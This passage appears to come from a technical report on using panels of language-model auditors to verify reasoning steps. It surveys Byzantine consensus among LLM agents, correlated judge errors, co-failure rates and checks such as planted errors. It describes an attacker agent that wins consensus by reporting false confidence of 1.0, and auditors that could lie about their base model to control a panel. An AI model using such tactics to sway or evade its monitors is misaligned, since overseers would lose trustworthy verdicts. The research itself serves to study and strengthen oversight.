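In this method, each agent answers a question and receives a confidence score, which either the agent states or a small classifier estimates from the model's hidden states. Agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. When all agents could communicate with each other and the scores came from hidden states, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3% to 100% on both school maths and questions about safe behaviour. Stated confidence worked less well, raising the share from 70%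 to 90% on the maths questions and from 26% to 30% on safety.

The six "Byzantine" agents in these tests were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In the tests that used stated confidence, for example, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the faulty ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions in each test so that the stronger model would do well and the weaker one badly. Even so, the starting figure of 70% on maths means the "Byzantine" agents gave the right answer at least 65% of the time.

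The result shows that confidence can indicate which of several honest models is likely to be right, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Lamport and colleagues, which covers participants who may behave in any way. A dishonest agent can claim to be certain, and under the averaging rule, one agent that reports a confidence of 1.0 for a wrong answer beats six that report 0.95 for the right one.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and tests it in networks of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker. The attacker sent a weak model's answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. In a fully connected network using Zheng and colleagues' method, this one attacker, well under a third of the seven agents, reduced the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50% on maths problems and from 85% to 17% on commonsense questions.

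In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. Of the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F of the worst, where F is the largest number of faulty neighbours it expects. It then revises its answer using the rest. In the same two tests, the strong agents ended at 78% and 82%, close to where they had started.

The method also works in networks where agents can reach only some of the others, if there are enough links. For any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Discarding F answers then cannot cut the network into isolated parts. Lee and colleagues prove that each agent keeps at least one answer, and that every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns those scores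 itself, so the guarantee depends on its judgement, and an overconfident agent may still discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

Another test used a much stronger model, with four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol facing three attackers on problems from a mathematics competition. The honest agents had solved every problem before any exchange. After six rounds, their accuracy was 10% with Zheng and colleagues' method and 93.3% with Lee and colleagues' method.

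A plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, because four of the seven agents were right every time, so discussion could only lower the score in this test. Sealed votes like TRUST's avoid that risk. Discussion may still help when agents start out wrong, as some of the weaker models in the other tests did. Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of attack and networks of no more than nine agents, so a more sophisticated attack might do more damage.

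Classical protocols also assume that honest participants follow the procedure exactly. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models do so when the procedure is only described to them. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on any one of the honest agents' starting numbers. The game ended when at least two-thirds of the agents voted to stop.

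Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, even with no faulty agents. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Of the two models, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Warning the agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although no agents were malicious.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They rarely settled on an invalid number. The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so they could not send conflicting messages as the traitorous commander does. Both models are small by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better at such a simple game.

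A designer can avoid most of this problem by leaving the procedure to ordinary software, as TRUST does, and asking the models only for their verdicts. The software executes the voting rule exactly, but the auditors' verdicts can still be wrong. Castro and Liskov's fault limit also depends on replicas failing independently. They recommend giving each replica its own software, operating system, password and administrator, all different from the others', so that one flaw or one attacker cannot disable several at once. Auditors built on the same language model do not have this separation.

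## Correlated errors and the number of effective votes

Auditors built on the same language model, or on models trained in similar ways, tend to be wrong about the same segments. Error correlation, written φ, measures how strong this tendency is, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for auditors who always err together. If two auditors each err at the rate ε, the chance that both are wrong about a segment is

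ε² + φ × ε(1 − ε)

If two auditors are each wrong on 5% of segments (ε = 0.05) and their errors are moderately correlated (φ = 0.4), both are wrong on 2.15% of segments. That is almost nine times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

### From correlation to effective votes

On a large independent panel, the share of wrong votes stays close to its average, so wrong votes rarely form a majority. Correlation makes that share swing more widely. Count each wrong vote as 1 and each right vote as 0, so that one auditor's vote has a variance of v = ε(1 − ε). The total for n auditors has a variance of n × v from the separate votes, plus φ × v for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of auditors. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of wrong votes:

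(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ)

For N independent auditors the variance would be v/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

N = n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 therefore have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here, and adding more judges of the same sort cannot raise it above that limit. Yang and colleagues derive the same limit from the variance, which levels off at v × φ instead of shrinking to zero.

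Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a more extreme example, in which the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgments removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it still reduces random error to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The panel is therefore much more consistent than any one member but almost as biased.

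The number of effective votes measures redundancy and does not by itself give a panel's accuracy. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by three language models, proves that, under one model of correlated voting, a three-member majority loses accuracy steadily as φ rises, until it is no better than a single voter. If each voter is right 70% of the time, its formula gives the majority an accuracy of 78.4% at φ = 0 and 72.2% at φ = 0.4.

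The same model works for larger panels. It gives each item its own error rate, and the spread of those rates produces the correlation. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), it predicted the accuracy of juries made of one repeated model to within two percentage points. For a TRUST panel of five language models that each err 5% of the time, with four passes needed, increasing φ from 0 to 0.391 raises the predicted rate of false passes from 0.003% to 1.7% and of false rejections from 2.3% to 6.5%. The panel would still pass fewer flawed segments than a single language model, but it would reject more sound ones.

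### Nine judges from seven families

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured how far a varied panel of language models falls short of independence. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Its main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open.

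Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct. Each sample had equal numbers of items with low, moderate and high human disagreement. In one of the datasets, AlphaNLI, the judges chose the more plausible of two explanations. A fourth test used RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and each item has a fixed correct choice.

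To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli recorded how often each model gave each answer, separately for each correct label and each level of human disagreement. A simulation then drew nine independent votes per item from those rates and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times for every item.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge | Independent simulation |
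|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the majority was right 22 percentage points less often than the simulation predicted. Items that people found hard account for little of this gap. The simulation already allowed for human disagreement, and doing so explained 6.8% of the gap with three levels of disagreement and 13.5% with ten.

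Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right when they all agreed. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right on 63.1% of items.

The best single judge nearly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. A user without the correct answers could not have known which judge to choose, and the best one varied by dataset. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Still, adding judges helped little. On MNLI, a set of five judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average, and for six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority slightly more accurate.

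Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers did not help either, leaving between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced the number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This result is discouraging for audits, where one would naturally ask auditors to think through a step.

Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same datasets, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people because the human figure is for ten votes rather than nine, and because the human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share is not counted. Kohli also drew the ten votes at random from all the labels for an item, so the estimate does not reflect any habits that particular annotators have in common.

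*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) supports the same conclusion for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. TRUST's human auditors may therefore add more independent votes than its language models do, although the humans are wrong more often.

### From contested sentences to reasoning steps

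Checking a reasoning step resembles Kohli's task because both require deciding whether one statement follows from others. But everyday inference depends on how literally a reader takes the words. Most people might infer that a man playing a guitar on a stage has an audience, while a strict reader might not. If all nine models read strictly, Kohli's method would record nine correlated errors, even though the models only follow a more literal convention than most people do.

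Even a few ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. Suppose auditors err independently on 5% of items and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. Auditors who judge a mislabelled item correctly are then all marked wrong together, which raises the measured correlation to 0.45. Nine such auditors would appear to have two effective votes instead of nine.

Some of Kohli's results suggest that contested labels explain only part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, only slightly more than on the full set. RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the highest correlation, though a fixed answer can still be wrong. The cleanest evidence comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), in which pairs of models judged true and false claims. One dataset of curated statements,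 such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", has almost no labelling errors. The models' errors on it still had a correlation of 0.28, which would limit a panel of any size to 3.6 effective votes.

Errors are also highly correlated when models do mathematics and science. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models solve problems separately and compared their final answers. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. When four models from different families agreed, they were still right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions.

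Agreement is such strong evidence on MATH-500 because a maths problem has many wrong answers, and models that fail usually give different ones. Auditors who vote pass or fail don't have this protection. A flawed segment has only one wrong verdict, so auditors who miss the flaw for unrelated reasons still cast the same vote. Multiple-choice tests offer little more protection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

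*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) directly tests the checking of mathematical steps, though with repeated votes by one model. On one task with perturbed items, majority voting cut gpt-oss-20b's score from 76.3% to 32.0%. If these scores are plain accuracies, voting alone cannot explain the drop, because a model with 76% average accuracy must be right in most of its attempts on more than half of the items. The sampling settings probably changed its verdicts too. The paper argues that voting does damage by reinforcing a wrong rule that a model applies consistently. Voting worked better after training gave a model a sounder rule.

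A panel with few effective votes can still be useful if its members are accurate and the question is clear. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven model families with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported stated facts such as a colour. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes. Its majority agreed with the reference labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, more often than any single judge did. An expert reviewed 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed and overturned none.

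These results somewhat overstate the panel's accuracy. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without review because the panel's majority had agreed with the program that generated them. The 100 unanimous cases also came from this group, so the expert was checking labels on which the panel and the program already agreed. Still, this panel was much more accurate than Kohli's MNLI panel with a similar number of effective votes, because finding "silver finish" in a product description is much easier than settling a contested inference. Audit segments range in difficulty between these two tasks.

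### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes in the answers of more than 350 models. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. This rate differs from φ, which measures how often two models are wrong together, whether or not they give the same answer.

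Kim and colleagues estimated that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models built on the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often on HELM and 5 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. This may be partly because accurate models get only hard or misleading questions wrong. An operator who picks the most accurate models for a panel therefore also tends to pick models that make the same errors.

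The same study shows that an auditor can also miss errors it shares with the model it audits. Using one model's answers as the marking key inflated the scores of less accurate models, particularly those from the same developer, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. Selecting auditors at random does not prevent this if most of the pool resembles the model that wrote the trace.

Newer and differently designed models also repeat each other's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with two classifiers that return only probabilities for the permitted answers. The language models repeated 96.0% of one classifier's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, compared with about half if their errors were independent. On graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Rao and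 Callison-Burch note that noisy labels, or judges marking more harshly than people do, could produce that pattern.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more variety among strong models that check AI agents' work. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge and a lenient one make different errors, which lowers φ when it is measured on sound and flawed work together. But the two lenient judges may still miss the same flaws, so an operator who wants to limit false passes should measure correlation on flawed segments alone.

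### Mixing model families

Choosing auditors from different model families, the usual remedy, made little difference in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93.

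Gorbett and colleagues tested the remedy on 15 models from five families, using five datasets. They studied false agreement, which occurs when two auditors both accept the same false claim. If the auditors accept false claims at rates ε₁ and ε₂, and φ is the correlation of their errors on those claims, then false agreement occurs at the rate

ε₁ε₂ + φ × √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) × ε₂(1 − ε₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The verdicts in this test came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a truth judgement from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

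Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs, where they raised the first term. But false agreement barely changed in a fairer comparison without them, because lower correlation reduces only the second term. That term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% with the first kind of probe and from 4.6% to 4.3% with the second.

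If two auditors each accept 22% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 11.0% of the time. Reducing φ to 0.26 lowers this to 9.3%, while halving each auditor's error rate lowers it to 4.7%. Across individual pairs in the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models an operator chose mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

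Correlation matters more on larger panels, because independent errors rarely produce many wrong votes at once. In the model of correlated voting used above, five auditors with the same 22% error rate and a quorum of four pass 9.7% of false claims at φ = 0.36, 7.2% at φ = 0.26 and 1.0% at φ = 0. Mixing families would remove about a quarter of this panel's false passes, but it would still pass far more false claims than an independent panel.

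Changing the prompts helps even less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) prompted one model to use different strategies across repeated attempts at competition problems, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but the errors remained correlated. In the study by Scarinci and colleagues, three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

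An operator could instead choose auditors by how they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a data-compression program to compare the order and structure of two models' responses, without needing correct answers. On all ten groups of tests, model pairs that differed more on this measure failed together less often. Sets of five models chosen this way also failed together less than other equally capable sets.

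### Reweighting the votes

If some judges are redundant, giving them less weight might recover part of the loss. Kohli tried two established methods: Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using correct answers, and weighting judges by their measured accuracy. The best result came from Dawid–Skene on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed about 11% of the gap to the simulation of independent judges. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

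A third method set the weights from the correlations between judges. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli left it out of the headline result because it was unstable.

Kohli concludes that the judges' correlation is the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote. The second claim is true of the effective-vote formula but is a poor guide to accuracy, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme and would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI. Finding the best judge requires items with known correct answers, but accuracy weighting used them too and gained nothing on SNLI, because it gives judges of similar accuracy almost equal weights.

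Methods that model the correlation have done better in other studies. If three of five auditors always vote alike, they decide every majority vote, even when the other two disagree with them. A method that accounted for the redundancy would count the three as one vote, so the other two would outvote them.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and let that differ between items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no. They learn this from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items. The results below compare their best method with voting when there are six judges.

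| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Modelling the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

*CARE*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. With 11 to 20 small judges, it reduced the average scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote, and it was the most accurate method on five of six datasets with yes-or-no or preference labels.

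Kohli argues that such methods would face the same limit but did not test them, and none of these studies tried them on reasoning steps. These methods must also distinguish quality from distraction. By default, one version assumes that quality is the strongest shared factor in the judges' scores. If most auditors accept the same plausible but invalid step, that assumption may favour their mistake. It would be safer to identify quality using a small set of segments with known answers.

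TRUST could collect the votes these methods need, since its ledger records who judged which segment. But it draws a new panel each time, so many pairs of auditors would rarely judge the same segment. Estimating correlations between base models would be more practical than estimating them between individual auditors.

### Counting faults by shared cause

Byzantine fault bounds count faulty participants, which suits computers that fail independently. Suppose a panel of nine auditors needs six passing votes to certify a segment, and three auditors run on each of three base models. Six auditors must wrongly pass a flawed segment for the panel to certify it. If auditors with the same base model always vote alike, a single flaw shared by two of the models can produce all six wrong votes.

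| What goes wrong | Wrong votes | A flawed segment | A sound segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor makes an isolated mistake | 1 | Stopped | Passes |
| One base model has a flaw | 3 | Stopped | Passes, if the other six are right |
| Two base models share a flaw | 6 | Certified | Rejected |

Adding seats doesn't change this. With 90 seats split equally among the same three models and a quorum of 60, the shared flaw still produces enough wrong votes to reach it. Operators should therefore count the separate causes that could produce wrong votes and the seats each could affect.

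If each of the three base models independently passes 5% of flawed segments, two or more of them will pass the same segment in 0.7% of cases where it is flawed. With nine independent auditors that have the same 5% error rate, six or more would pass only 0.0001% of flawed segments. Any weakness that two models share raises the 0.7% figure.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models shared causes with nine voters and an occasional shared failure that raises every voter's error rate at once. Suppose this failure occurs on 2% of flawed segments, where each auditor then votes to pass with probability 0.9 instead of the usual 0.05. At least six of the nine would vote to pass about 2.0% of all flawed segments, almost entirely because of the shared failure, and a much larger panel would do no better. The error correlation on flawed segments would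 be only 0.23, so a modest average correlation can hide a serious shared weakness. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found this in practice, with all models failing together far more often than their average correlation predicted.

Auditors can make correlated errors even when they use different base models. Three computers running the same algebra program have one effective vote between them, and every auditor depends on the model that split the reasoning trace.

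An operator could cap the number of seats per base model, counting fine-tuned versions as the same model. If each model had at most two of the nine seats, a flaw shared by two models would produce at most four wrong votes, too few to certify a flawed segment but enough to block a sound one. The cap also relies on auditors truthfully reporting which model they run, and someone trying to control a panel would have reason to lie.

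## When every auditor is wrong at once

Capping the seats per base model limits the number of wrong votes when one or two models share a flaw, but it doesn't help when every model on the panel has that flaw. The co-failure rate, c, is the fraction of items that all the auditors get wrong.

Suppose nine auditors each misjudge 10% of segments, sound and flawed alike. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on about 0.09% of segments, and all nine are wrong on one in a billion. Now suppose that half of each auditor's errors come from a single cause, such as a false belief that every model absorbed from the same textbooks. That cause fools all nine auditors on 5% of segments. On the rest they err independently, each at a rate of 5.3%, which keeps each auditor's overall error rate at 10%. The co-failure rate is then

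c = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁹

The second term is about three in a trillion, so c is 5% for all practical purposes.

| Passes needed | Independent errors: flawed passed | Shared cause: flawed passed | Shared cause: sound rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5.004% | 5.004% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 5.000% | 5.07% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 5.000% | 42% |

When auditors' errors share a cause, raising the threshold from a simple majority to unanimity prevents almost no false passes and rejects 42% of sound segments. If every auditor passes a flawed segment, the vote meets any threshold, whatever the panel size, so the false-pass rate cannot fall below the co-failure rate on flawed segments.

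A tenth auditor unaffected by the shared cause could stop these false passes, but only if one objection were enough to block a segment. Under TRUST's two-thirds rule, the other nine would outvote the tenth.

### Why pairwise correlation does not give the rate

Error correlation is easier to estimate than co-failure because it can be measured two auditors at a time. In the nine-auditor example, φ is 0.47. But groups of auditors with the same error rate and the same φ can have very different co-failure rates. The earlier model of correlated voting, in which each item has its own error rate, gives a co-failure rate of 1.2% instead of the example's 5%. With 90 auditors, the model's rate drops to 0.12%, while the shared cause in the example still makes every auditor wrong 5% of the time.

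The average correlation between pairs of auditors doesn't determine how often all the auditors are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, by Josef Chen, proves this with two cases, each with three auditors who are wrong half the time. The table compares them with a case where the errors are independent.

| Auditors wrong on an item | Case A | Case B | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
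| None | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| One | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Two | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All three | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

In every column, any two auditors are both wrong on 25% of items, so φ is 0. But the co-failure rate is 0% in case A and 25% in case B. The majority vote also differs in accuracy and is wrong on 75% of items in case A and 25% in case B.

Chen also looked for this effect in real models. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers answered the same 330 competition mathematics problems, and there were 17 that no model answered correctly. That is a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), about 2.5 times the 2.1% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. The prediction was accurate for a pool of two models but fell further short as the pool grew, which is what a shared cause would produce.

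The calculation is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the gap at 32 times because it used the correlation between right-or-wrong marks instead of the correlation between the underlying tendencies to fail, which the statistical model requires.

The 5.2% figure is probably still too high as a measure of the models' own errors. The best model in Chen's pool solved only 83.6% of the problems. Liu had Qwen3-235B, a version of which was also in that pool, answer the full set of 500 problems 12 times each, and its majority answer was right on 95.2%. All 12 answers were wrong on just seven problems. Even if all seven were among Chen's 330, they would be only 2.1% of them. Some of the 17 failures may therefore have come from answers that were cut off, or from a grading program that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. These would also be shared causes of failure,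 but they would come from the test rather than the models. The proof that pairwise correlation cannot determine c does not depend on the measured figure.

### What the ceiling means for pass-or-fail votes

Chen derives a general limit from the co-failure rate, c. Any method that returns one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, is right at most 1 − c of the time. If all the models are wrong on 5.2% of problems, no such method can exceed 94.8% accuracy.

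For an audit, this limit is real but weak, because a panel with a low co-failure rate can still perform badly. Nine auditors who each toss a coin are all wrong on only one segment in 512, so the ceiling on their accuracy is 99.8%, but their majority is wrong half the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives a milder example. Its 15-model vote scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given.

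Lucky guesses can also hide shared ignorance. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When 18 models answered 79 of these questions without seeing the options, all 18 got 10 of them wrong (12.7%). A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a large pool nearly always includes a lucky guess. An auditor that guesses between only two verdicts is right even more often.

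An operator who requires q passes should therefore measure the false-pass rate, which is how often at least q auditors pass the same flawed segment. The co-failure rate is a lower bound on the false-pass rate, and the two are equal only when the panel requires unanimity.

### Why the votes cannot reveal a shared error

A unanimous vote looks the same whether the segment is sound or every auditor has made the same error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the corresponding result for judges who give numerical scores. Suppose five judges each give a proof about 8 out of 10. The proof may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges added three points because they trust confident prose. The scores are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. Doing so requires outside evidence or an assumption about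 how the judges err.

Their analysis also explains why disagreement is a poor alarm. Split each judge's error into a shared part, s, and an individual part, u, and assume that the parts are independent and that u varies equally for every judge. For n judges, the typical disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores, is then

Var(u) × (n − 1)/n

Averaging reduces u but not the shared part, and disagreement depends only on u. An operator who sends only split votes to a human reviewer will therefore never send the errors that every judge makes.

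Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured this blind spot in a working system. Four language models read extracts from 15,600 annual reports of US companies and recorded whether each report stated a numerical limit imposed by a lender, such as a maximum debt ratio. Gun then changed one rule that all four shared, so that findings from loan contracts attached to the reports also counted. The share of reports each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

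Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. Of 220 reports in which all four models had found no limit, 16 did state one. Gun traced all 16 misses to rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received and which clauses the prompt told them to record, and none to simple oversight. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, Gun estimates that about 5% of such unanimous verdicts are wrong.

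TRUST's auditors have the same weakness, since they all depend on one splitter.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Logic can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is called the consistency floor because the true rate of shared false acceptance cannot be lower.

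The check misses models that are wrong but consistent. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, they also accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error in 6% of the pairs. In the other four, they accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same to the check as a correct verdict.

In tests on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. It proves least about auditors trained to answer consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

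The opposite claim also has to contradict the original. "Some patients improved" and "Some patients did not improve" can both be true, so accepting both doesn't show that an auditor is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues took their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but for an audit someone would have to write an opposite for every segment, probably using another language model.

TRUST could apply the idea to whole panels by sending a claim to one panel and its opposite to another. If both claims passed, at least one certificate would be false. This would double the number of votes, so an operator would probably do it only for a sample of segments.

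### Confronting a unanimous verdict with counter-evidence

Another check is to look for evidence against a unanimous verdict and see whether the auditors change their minds. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Unanimously Wrong*, using multiple-choice medical questions. Their panel was a single small model, Qwen3-8B, answering each question eight times, so "unanimous" means that all eight answers matched. On three question sets, the panel was unanimous on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On the hardest set, MedXpertQA, it was unanimous on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. A panel of different models should do better, though probably not well on questions this hard.

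For each unanimous answer in the three easier sets, the model wrote search queries for evidence against it. A search tool then found medical documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents in view. The majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

The documents caused these changes, rather than the challenge itself. On MedQA, the set with the lowest error rate, telling the model to reconsider without any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous verdicts. Irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong verdicts.

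The check overturns wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, but it removes few errors. Of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, 100 were wrong. The check overturned 14 of those and about 27 of the 646 right ones, so two-thirds of its alarms were false. Of the answers that survived, 12.2% were wrong, compared with 13.4% before the check. A verdict that changes is worth reviewing, but surviving the check makes a verdict only slightly more trustworthy.

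Wang and colleagues made the check more informative by counting how many of the eight answers did not change and testing whether the written reasons supported one another. They then set a cutoff using questions with known answers. The system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error rate of 9.0%, and withheld its answers to the rest. The cutoff has to be set separately for each kind of question. When they pooled two of the question sets, no cutoff met their targets.

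Searching documents can expose the model's mistake only if they contain evidence against it and the model recognises that evidence. If an outdated treatment guideline misled the model and the library holds only that guideline, the search will find nothing to contradict it.

### Planting known errors

An operator can also insert errors on purpose and count how many the panel passes. If the panel misses planted errors at a true rate of r, the chance that it misses none of n is

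(1 − r)ⁿ

A panel that misses 1% of errors has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 planted errors. If a panel does catch all 300, its miss rate is therefore below about 1%, at 95% confidence. More generally, when a panel misses none of n planted errors, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

| Planted errors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
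|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A panel can pass a small test by luck. One with a 5% shared blind spot would catch all 30 planted errors about 21% of the time. The planted errors must be varied, because 300 copies of one arithmetic slip test the panel on little more than one error. TRUST draws a new panel for each segment, so the limit would apply to its panels on average and not to any particular one. Planted errors can also affect auditors' pay, which changes their incentive to read carefully.

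The limit covers only errors like those planted. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test that planted faults in AI agents' work on clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grading program caught 91% of the faults overall but passed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A tester who had not planted skipped checks would have missed this weakness. The fault also occurs naturally. A separate rule-based checker found that the agent had not retrieved the laboratory result it needed in nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grading program had accepted.

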